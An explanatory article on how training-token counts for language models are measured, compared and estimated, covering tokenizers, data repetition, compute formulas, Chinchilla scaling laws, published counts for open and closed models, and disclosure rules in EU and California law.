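# How many training tokens an open-checkpoint language model needs to match leading models, and what token counts show about efficiency and data quality

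## What does a training-token count measure?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it by running text through it in batches and adjusting its parameters, or weights (the numbers inside it), after each batch to improve its predictions. They usually report the total amount of text as a training-token count, which for recent models runs into the trillions. These counts are also used to compare models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Olmo 3* that a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, came close to matching an Alibaba model of the same size after training on roughly one-sixth as many tokens. The meaning of such a comparison depends partly on what a token is.

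### One text, several counts

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts. It is often a whole common word, and otherwise a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens. Developers typically build a tokenizer by splitting a sample of text into characters, merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a single unit, and repeating the merge step until the list of units (the vocabulary) reaches the size they want. Strings that were frequent in the sample end up as single tokens, and rare ones are split into several. With a larger vocabulary, the same text usually becomes fewer tokens.

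The count depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing" is 18 tokens for Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models, 15 for Llama 3 and 16 for Llama 4. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026), which gives this example, measured characters per token for ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The most and least compact tokenizers differed by 100% on emoji and strings of digits, and by about 20 to 50% on the other kinds of text.

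Gaps of that size matter at the scale of a training run. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has 128,000. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's team measured both on a sample of English and got 3.17 characters per token for the old tokenizer and 3.94 for the new. Two developers who each announce "15 trillion tokens" could therefore mean:

- with the Llama 2 tokenizer, 15 trillion × 3.17 ≈ 48 trillion characters;
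- with the Llama 3 tokenizer, 15 trillion × 3.94 ≈ 59 trillion characters.

The user of Llama 3's tokenizer has trained on 24% more text, equal to 18.6 trillion of the older tokenizer's tokens. This ratio applies to English prose. It will be different for code and text in other languages, which made up about a quarter of Llama 3's actual training mix.

Dolma, the open corpus behind the Allen Institute's first models, provides a larger measurement. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) counted its tokens with the LLaMA tokenizer. Walsh, Bhagia and colleagues (*OLMo*, 2024) counted the tokens in the same 11,519 gigabytes with a tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model.

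| Part of Dolma | Gigabytes | LLaMA tokens (billions) | GPT-NeoX tokens (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9,812 | 2,479 | 2,180 | 1.14 |
| Code | 1,043 | 411 | 342 | 1.20 |
| Reddit posts | 339 | 89 | 80 | 1.11 |
| Scientific papers | 268 | 70 | 57 | 1.23 |
| Books | 20.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.15 |
| Encyclopedias | 16.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.16 |
| Total | 11,519 | 3,059 | 2,668 | 1.15 |

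The choice of tokenizer can change the token count of the same text by nearly 400 billion, more than the total used to train some models from 2022 and 2023. The ratio between two tokenizers' counts also varies with the kind of text, so a conversion factor from one corpus is only a rough guide to another.

Token counts differ more between tokenizers in languages other than English. *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Llama 2 tokenizer averages 3.78 bytes per token in English but only 1.87 in Chinese, while the Megrez tokenizer, designed for those two languages, averages 4.28 and 5.02. A trillion Llama 2 tokens of Chinese would be about 370 billion Megrez tokens. The Llama 2 count is higher because the original LLaMA vocabulary covers fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and the tokenizer splits each of the others into three or four single-byte tokens. *Efficient and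 Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that adding Chinese entries to the vocabulary roughly halved the count. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, compared 24 tokenizers over 15 languages and also found large differences.

Some models also train on images. An image token usually represents a small patch of the picture and has no length in characters, so readers can't convert a mixed total of text and image tokens into an amount of text unless the developer reports the split.

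### Pretraining, repeats and what outsiders can check

A training-token count normally covers pretraining, the long first stage in which the model is trained only to predict the next token in a corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. The count seldom includes tokens from this stage.

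A training-token count covers every token processed in pretraining, including repeats, so it can exceed the number of unique tokens in the corpus. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every model in the suite from the research collective EleutherAI on 299,892,736,000 tokens. For half of the models, they first removed near-duplicate documents from the corpus, which left 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times. They found no sign that the second pass hurt benchmark scores. OLMo-7B, the Allen Institute's first model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from a 2-trillion-token sample of Dolma, so the last 0.46 trillion were repeats in a new order. Walsh and colleagues expected this repetition to have a negligible effect.

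The number of unique tokens in a corpus depends on how similar two documents must be before one counts as a copy. Measured with the same tokenizer, the Pythia corpus held 334 billion tokens before deduplication and 207 billion after. Developers also repeat material on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues upsampled documents they rated as high in quality for the Olmo 3 corpus, so even one pass over such a mix can contain the same document several times.

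Outsiders know these details about Pythia and OLMo because the developers released the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, one every 2.1 billion tokens plus a few very early ones. Anyone can compare the checkpoints from 100 billion and 200 billion tokens to measure what the second hundred billion added.

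Open-checkpoint models, which many papers call "fully open", include Pythia, the Olmo series and Stanford's Marin. An outsider can recount their training data with any tokenizer, look for repeats, and search for leaked benchmark questions (contamination). An open-weight model, such as Llama or Qwen, comes with its final parameters and tokenizer but without its training data. Outsiders can count the parameters and run any test, but they have to take the token count on trust. The developer's own figures can disagree. The usual count for Llama 2, which the research group Epoch AI lists in its data on notable models, is 2 trillion tokens, but Meta's later Llama 3 report gives 1.8 trillion, and nobody outside Meta can settle which is right. A closed model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, is available only as a service, so outsiders can examine only its answers. Soldaini and colleagues noted that the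 developers of such models do not disclose even the size of the corpus.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

Tokens alone do not fix what a training run costs, because a bigger model does more arithmetic on each one. The usual approximation is

FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. Kaplan and colleagues gave an early version of it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* has the derivation. On the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, costs twice as much: two operations to find the correction for the parameter itself, and two more to carry the error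 signal back to earlier layers. Two plus four is six.

The formula omits the comparisons that a model makes between tokens in its input (the attention step). In typical designs, these increase the computation by a fraction of about T/(8D), where T is the input length in tokens and D is the model's internal width. The largest Llama 3 model has a width of 16,384 and was pretrained on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, so the comparisons add about 6%. For this model, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported.

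For a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, roughly the size of the larger Olmo 3 run, the sum is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

Training compute scales with the number of tokens, not characters. Meta's team pointed out that Llama 3's more compact tokenizer let the model train on more text for the same compute, a gain that a token count doesn't show.

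A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's data. Using all of them would overstate the compute eighteenfold. Llama 3's largest model processed almost the same number of tokens as DeepSeek-V3 but needed about eleven times the compute.

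"Efficient" can therefore mean at least two things. Sample efficiency is how few training tokens a model needs to reach a given score, and compute efficiency is how few operations it needs. The two can differ because a developer can use the same number of operations to train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this trade in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), about 300 billion training tokens. They used the same compute to train a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its score of 67.5% on one broad knowledge test was more than 7% higher. Chinchilla made better use of the compute, but Gopher looks more efficient by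 token count alone because it came close to Chinchilla's performance with about a fifth of the text.

The number of training tokens per parameter describes this split. It is about 1 for Gopher and exactly 20 for Chinchilla. From more than 400 smaller runs, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and tokens should grow in step, and a ratio of about 20 became the rule of thumb. The imaginary 32-billion-parameter model above has a ratio of 188. Under the rule, the same 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations would train a 98-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, and the rule predicts a lower training error for that model. Judged by token count, the larger model would look three times as efficient, although both take the same number of operations to train. It would also need about three times as much computation for every query.

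Because of that running cost, few developers now keep to 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio is optimal only for minimising training error on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people has good reason to train a small one on more tokens than that. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 214 tokens per parameter. The optimum also seems to vary. Meta's own experiments, with its own data and tokenizer, pointed to about 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest model, a ratio of 41. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 got 22 tokens per parameter in total and 400 per active parameter. Researchers who apply the rule of 20 to such models tend to count active parameters, as in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), where a model with 1 billion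 active parameters gets about 20 billion tokens.

### What the scores measure

Both kinds of efficiency are defined for a given score, and benchmarks differ in what they test. The comparisons here rely mostly on three types of benchmark.

Mathematical reasoning tests require a worked solution. GSM8K consists of school word problems like "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have?" MATH uses harder problems from competitions, like "For how many integers n is n² − 6n + 5 negative?"

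MMLU, the broad multiple-choice knowledge test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, covers dozens of school and professional subjects with questions such as "Which organ produces insulin? (A) liver (B) pancreas (C) kidney (D) spleen." Random guessing scores about 25% because each question lists four possible answers.

In the third kind of benchmark, the model has to recall a fact from memory. Natural Questions uses queries that people typed into Google ("when did the berlin wall come down"). Jeopardy uses clues in the style of the American quiz show ("This river flows through Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade"). The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 49.0 on Natural Questions when it has to produce the answer itself, but 78.0 on a multiple-choice version.

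Some evidence suggests that these are different abilities and not just different formats. Ettinger and colleagues collected 23,000 benchmark results from 70 models and grouped together the tests that ranked the models in a similar order. The main groups were mathematics, code, multiple-choice questions and free answers, although the team then moved a few tests by hand so that each group kept a single format. A model can match a rival on one group and trail it on another, so a claim that one model matches another needs to include the name of the test. Developers also compare models' raw prediction error, which they divide by bytes instead of tokens (bits per byte) to account for differences between tokenizers.

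### The "per-token" argument of 2024

In early 2024, when the Allen Institute released the first OLMo models, Nathan Lambert, a researcher there, wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that models should be "judged on parameter plus token budget", and that training efficiency per token was the right way to look at them that year. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, he listed 2.5 trillion training tokens for OLMo, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 300 billion for Pythia. He said that OLMo slightly outperformed Llama 2 by training on about 20% more tokens.

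With parameters held equal, this is a fair comparison. It also shows why Pythia's lower scores don't prove that its recipe was bad, because Pythia had 43 tokens per parameter and OLMo had about 350. But the 20% gap between OLMo and Llama 2 mixes two kinds of token. OLMo's count is in GPT-NeoX tokens, while Llama 2 kept its predecessor's 32,000-token vocabulary without substantial redesign, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026). At Dolma's ratio of 1.15 Llama tokens per GPT-NeoX token, OLMo's 2.46 trillion tokens become about 2.8 trillion Llama tokens. The gap is then about 40%, or nearly 60% if Meta's later figure of 1.8 trillion for Llama 2 is the right one. OLMo's narrow lead in scores therefore rested on much more extra text than the reported counts suggest, which makes it less impressive per token.

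The other weak point was Mistral 7B, a strong open-weight model of the same size whose developer had not published a token count. Lambert repeated a rumour that it was trained on two to four times as many tokens as Llama 2, and for that reason did not compare OLMo with it closely. Later in the same post, the rumoured count is three times OLMo's. Outsiders could not tell whether the rumour was true, which would make OLMo competitive for its token budget, or whether Mistral simply had a better training recipe.

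## How many tokens were leading models trained on, and what is undisclosed?

Many developers of open-weight models now publish their training token counts, a figure Mistral withheld. These counts have grown from about 2 trillion tokens in 2023 to as many as 45 trillion in 2026. The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini publish no counts for their current models, so outsiders must rely on estimates.

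### The published counts

The tables below give the developers' own totals. Epoch AI collected the figures for most models up to Kimi K2, usually with a quotation from the developer's report. The figures for the newest DeepSeek models come from DeepSeek-AI's reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Dense models, which are not divided into experts, use all their parameters for every token, so the last two columns are the same for them.

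| Model (developer) | Date | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | Mar 2022 | 70B | 1.4 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | Jul 2023 | 70B | 2.0 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Sep 2024 | 73B | up to 18 | 248 | 248 |
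| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | Dec 2024 | 671B / 37B | 14.8 | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) | Apr 2025 | 33B | 36 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2025 | 1T / 32B | 15.5 | 16 | 484 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | Dec 2025 | 309B / 15B | 27 | 87 | 1,800 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | Jan 2026 | 400B / 13B | 17 | 43 | 1,300 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | Mar 2026 | 120B / 12B | 25 | 210 | 2,100 |
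| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 284B / 13B | 32 | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 33 | 21 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sep 2026 | 552B / 16B | 45 | 82 | 2,810 |

The open-checkpoint models, with one exception, sit lower:

| Model (developer) | Date | Parameters, total / active | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
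| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | Jul 2025 | 3B | 11 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | Sep 2025 | 70B | 15 | 214 | 214 |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute) | Nov 2025 | 32B | about 6 | 190 | 190 |
| Marin 535B (Open Athena) | Nov 2026 | 535B / 23B | 18 | 34 | 780 |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | Dec 2026 | 9B | about 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Marin 535B, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, was trained on more text than Trinity Large or Kimi K2. Will Held, who prepares data for Marin, put recent open-weight models at 15 to 40 trillion tokens in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026). That range was already slightly out of date when it was published, because DeepSeek (2026) had released V4.1-Flash, trained on 45 trillion tokens, the day before.

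Token counts grew elevenfold in the little over two years between Chinchilla and Llama 3.1. Since then they have grown more slowly and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, yet the two were trained on 33 and 32 trillion tokens. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, gives about 10.5 trillion tokens each for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 32-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. These developers seem to build one corpus and train every model in the family on it. If so, the token count reflects the corpus, and the ratio of tokens to parameters, such as the 113 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, results from the choice of model size and not from a separate decision.

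Models trained on similar numbers of tokens can use very different amounts of compute, as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 did. Apertus 70B, a dense model, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train on 15 trillion tokens, while Marin 535B took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ on 18 trillion.

### What a published total leaves out

Published token counts don't always show how much data a particular model was trained on. Alibaba said it pretrained all the Qwen 2.5 models on a dataset "encompassing up to 18 trillion tokens", so some of them may have seen less. The 36 trillion for Qwen 3 is also a figure for the whole family's dataset. The comparison in which Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B on a sixth of the tokens therefore assumes that Qwen 3 32B was trained on all of that dataset once. Epoch AI's count for an older Alibaba model, Qwen-72B, is qualified with "assuming not trained for multiple epochs" (an epoch is one full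 pass through a dataset). Its entry for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 lists 8 trillion tokens followed by another trillion, with a note that it is unclear whether the extra trillion was new data or part of a second pass.

Continued training also makes token counts ambiguous. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by pretraining Kimi K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, so K2.5's token count is about 15 trillion or about 30 trillion, depending on whether one includes Kimi K2's original pretraining.

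Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that its model, which places particular emphasis on Korean, was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by its own tokenizer, and that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared. Few developers publish this conversion. Without it, Motif 3 would appear to have trained on less text than Kimi K2, when the two amounts may be close.

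DeepSeek's reports are among the more detailed ones for open-weight models, but they leave out much about the training data. *DeepSeek-V4* lists the kinds of text in the corpus (mathematics, code, web pages, and long documents such as scientific papers) but not their percentages or sources. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company published one ratio, seven tokens of text-only data to one of multimodal data, so about 5.6 trillion of the 45 trillion tokens come from multimodal data. Some of those 5.6 trillion are text tokens, because the multimodal data includes web pages and PDFs that mix text and images.

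The same report shows that DeepSeek repeats some data. Where a document appeared in both the text-only and the multimodal collection, the team kept the multimodal copy and "the larger epoch count of the two configurations". Documents therefore had different epoch counts, which the team did not publish, so 45 trillion training tokens could correspond to 40 trillion unique tokens or to 20 trillion. The team also removed text written by weaker models and poor machine translations, which it regarded as "implicit duplication" because such text mostly rewords what the corpus already contains. It did not say how much generated text it removed or kept.

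Readers cannot tell from the report how much distinct human-written text went into DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, which they would need to know to judge whether the model used its data well. None of this suggests that the totals are false.

When developers release the training configuration, outsiders can check at least the total token count. The LLM-jp-4 team published the number of training steps, and 3 million steps for 6.3 trillion tokens means 2.1 million tokens per step in the dense model's first phase. Outsiders can compare that with the batch size and sequence length in the public configuration files. Larry Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports 46.1 million tokens per step, so 18 trillion tokens should take about 390,000 steps, which anyone can check in the log.

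### Estimating a count from compute

When a developer gives no count, outsiders sometimes turn the compute formula around:

training tokens ≈ FLOPs ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Estimating a model's token count from its training compute requires good figures for both the compute and the number of active parameters. In two of Marin's earlier runs, a model with 16 billion active parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens using about 1 × 10²³ FLOPs, and a model with 2 billion trained on 10 trillion tokens using about 1.2 × 10²³. The token counts differ by a factor of ten even though the two runs used similar amounts of compute.

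The best-known attempt to estimate an undisclosed token count concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the model card, the document published alongside the model, training required 2.1 million H100-hours (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). The public weights show that the model has 5.1 billion active parameters. From these two figures, one forum analyst inferred that it was trained on 100 to 200 trillion tokens, several times any count in the tables above.

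The analyst converted 2.1 million H100-hours to 7.56 × 10⁹ seconds and assumed that training ran at 40% of the chip's peak speed, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and dividing by 6 × 5.1 billion gives about 198 trillion tokens. If the training used 16-bit numbers, the peak speed is half as high and the estimate is about 99 trillion.

Each step after the chip-hours is a guess. The table changes the guesses one at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

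| Assumption | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, 40% of peak speed, 6 operations per parameter per token, all hours spent on pretraining | 198 trillion |
| 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 99 trillion |
| 8 operations instead of 6, because the chips run the forward pass twice to save memory | 74 trillion |
| 30% of peak speed instead of 40% | 56 trillion |
| Half of the hours spent on something other than pretraining, such as reinforcement learning | 28 trillion |

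These assumptions are all plausible, but the last matters most. The analyst assumed the hours covered only pretraining, because the sentence appears in the model card's section on pretraining. But gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model that also went through a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. If "the training run" included that stage, the estimated token count drops accordingly. The formula also omits attention, which takes up a larger share of the computation in a model with so few active parameters. Including it would lower the estimate further.

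The analyst's method can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek published both its token count and its chip-hours. Pretraining took about 2.66 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Under the analyst's first set of assumptions, those hours would give 34.6 trillion tokens, but the real number was 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek did train largely with 8-bit numbers, so the error comes mostly from the assumed 40% utilization. By the formula, its chips ran at about 17% of their 8-bit peak. If OpenAI's chips also ran at 17%, the estimate for gpt-oss-120b would be about 85 trillion tokens.

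However, there is no particular reason to think OpenAI's chips did the same. Speed in practice depends on the model's design and the engineering around it, and it can change during a run. Dial called speed the main consideration in planning Marin 535B, ahead of how efficiently the architecture learns. David Hall, who leads the project, reported that an earlier Marin recipe had a theoretical speedup of 6.7-fold, of which the team achieved 3.6-fold on the chips it had (*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026)). The team had to measure that gap, which an outsider could only guess.

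So the model card is consistent with about 30 trillion to 200 trillion tokens. I would not put much weight on the upper end, mostly because that much text would be hard to find. Held's team gathered 152 open datasets for Marin and had 25 trillion tokens before removing duplicates. A company with its own web crawls and licensed material can collect more, but a count above 100 trillion would probably include a lot of repeated or generated text, a possibility the analyst also acknowledged.

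Estimates like these also appear in databases, where they can be mistaken for disclosures. Epoch AI lists 29 trillion training tokens for Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute. The entry includes no quotation from Mistral. Either number can be calculated from the other with the formula relating compute, parameters and tokens, so they are a single estimate. Epoch AI marks its figure of 6.2 trillion tokens for xAI's Grok-1 as speculative.

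### Closed models

For a closed model the number of active parameters is also secret, and analysts have to infer it from evidence such as the price of the service. They got something to check their estimates against in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss (the base model's prediction error) over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had released a similar chart a month earlier. Neither chart contains a token count, but Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same point that day. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish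 added that the big laboratories usually keep compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing Anthropic's would have a downside.

The analyst who had worked on gpt-oss-120b had also estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. After the disclosure the analyst went back over the assumptions in a reply on the forum LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Several could have been wrong at once:

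- Anthropic may have trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit.
- The chips that serve the model to customers may run at about 40% of capacity, where the analyst had supposed 60 to 70%. This changes the model size that one infers from the price.
- The model may have about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion.
- Anthropic may have aimed for 60 tokens per active parameter instead of 120.

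The analyst did not state how this changes the token count. The old assumptions of 120 tokens per parameter and 650 billion parameters imply 78 trillion tokens, and the new ones of 60 tokens per parameter and 450 billion parameters imply 27 trillion, about a third as many. The analyst made this revision in response to one sentence from Anthropic about compute. Because the analyst chose the ratio of tokens to parameters based on what seemed optimal, the resulting count can't be evidence that Anthropic used its tokens well or badly.

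The new ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOPs would allow at most 37 trillion training tokens for a model with 450 billion active parameters, or 167 trillion for one with 100 billion. Even these limits are too high, because backslashN noted a clarification from McCandlish that the compute figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Their share is unknown and has probably been growing. In *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for o1-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. It also estimated that developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four to five times a year. At that rate, reinforcement learning would soon have used more compute than pretraining.

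"Most" is also imprecise. The analyst noted that Anthropic's biggest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may be among those that took more than 10²⁶. The analyst also suspects, from the shape of the loss curves, that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining an existing model and release it again under a new version number. If so, a closed model, like Kimi K2.5, would have more than one correct token count, even inside the company.

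### What the law requires

Two laws oblige developers to describe their training data, and neither asks for an exact count.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The duty took effect in August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on sale, and it covers open-weight models too. The European Commission's template for the summary asks for the size of the data in broad bands. For text there are three boxes:

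- less than 1 billion tokens;
- 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens;
- more than 10 trillion tokens.

The middle box spans a factor of ten thousand. Chinchilla, Llama 2 and Olmo 3 would all fall in it, as would a model trained on a thousandth as much text. The top box has no upper limit, and every model in the first table from Llama 3.1 onwards belongs in it. A company that ticks it for a current frontier model discloses only that the model had more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which few people doubted. For example, gpt-oss-120b would fall in this box whether it had 28 trillion tokens or 198 trillion. The box also gives only the size of the data, so it doesn't show how many times a developer trained on it.

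California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges". The law does not define a data point as a token, so a developer could count documents, images or conversations. The law is more useful than the European bands in one respect, because developers must state whether they used synthetic data, though not how much.

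Compute thresholds give outsiders a little more information. California's SB 53, which covers safety at frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, so knowing whether a model exceeds that threshold gives either a minimum or a maximum for its training compute. IT之家 reported that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, partly because the higher one can miss capable models. Converting either threshold to a token count requires the model's active parameter count.

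A precise token count for a leading closed model would therefore have to come voluntarily from its developer. Regulators could easily improve disclosure by replacing the top band with several, such as 10 to 20, 20 to 50 and above 50 trillion tokens. That would reveal little a competitor could use, and it would have settled most of the argument about gpt-oss-120b.

### Who still releases data and checkpoints

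At the end of 2026, a few groups, mostly non-profit or publicly funded, still publish enough for outsiders to verify a token count. The 2025 releases in the second table came from the Allen Institute, the Swiss AI Initiative (a collaboration of public universities) and the company Hugging Face. The newest are Marin and Prelude.

Marin began as a Stanford project and joined Open Athena, a non-profit laboratory, in 2025. Hall described a team of ten, with a grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive to pay for computing. The team published the architecture, the data and its prediction of the final loss before the 535B run ended, and let the public follow the training live. Dial's account partly explains the figure of 18 trillion tokens. Marin had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July and wanted a model by December, which left about 80 days for training. That deadline helped determine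 the model's size, which in turn determined how much text the team could train on in the time available.

Open data can shrink after release. Marin publishes a registry of its sources, each fixed to a particular version where possible, but Held explained that it does not host copies, so that the original creators stay in control. If a creator withdraws a dataset, anyone who later tries to rebuild the corpus can't get it. The Stack v3, a code collection in the registry, changes regularly as programmers ask for their code to be removed. An outsider who recounts Marin's tokens in two years will probably get a slightly lower number.

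OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026, with weights, checkpoints, logs, code and the data for the main phase of training. The model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 80% were English, mathematics and code. DeepSeek does not disclose this kind of breakdown. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) reported that the consortium is still preparing the data for the final phase, about 2 trillion of those tokens, for publication. Checkpoints from before and after that phase are available, so researchers can measure how much it improved the model, but they can't yet examine the data used.

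## How much do extra tokens help?

Extra training tokens lower a model's prediction error, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, formulas they fit to the results of many training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. The best-known law comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which also produced the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

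### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, its average prediction error. To compute the loss on a text, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, reverse the sign, and average over all the tokens. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69, and 15% gives 1.90.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted this formula to the losses:

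loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constants they found are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from having a limited amount of training text. Doubling the tokens divides the third term by 2^0.28, or about 1.21, which reduces it by about 18%. Halving it takes about 12 times as many tokens. More tokens don't change the other two terms.

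### A worked example

For a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3 and of Qwen 3 32B, the second term is 406.4 / (32 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.109. With 6 trillion tokens, the third term is 410.7 / (6 × 10¹²)^0.28, also about 0.109, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.109 + 0.109 ≈ 1.907. The table repeats the calculation for other token counts. Its last column converts the loss to the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

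| Training tokens | Third term | Predicted loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.179 | 1.978 | 13.8% |
| 2 trillion | 0.148 | 1.947 | 14.3% |
| 6 trillion | 0.109 | 1.907 | 14.8% |
| 12 trillion | 0.089 | 1.888 | 15.1% |
| 36 trillion | 0.066 | 1.865 | 15.5% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.799 | 16.5% |

Going from 1 trillion tokens to 6 trillion lowers the loss by 0.071. The next 30 trillion lower it by only 0.043, or 2.2%.

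A developer could also close that last gap with a bigger model. At 6 trillion tokens, a loss of 1.865 requires about 139 billion parameters, 4.3 times as many as the small model has. Training the bigger model would take less compute, 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs against 6.9 × 10²⁴ for the small model on 36 trillion tokens, but each answer would take 4.3 times as much.

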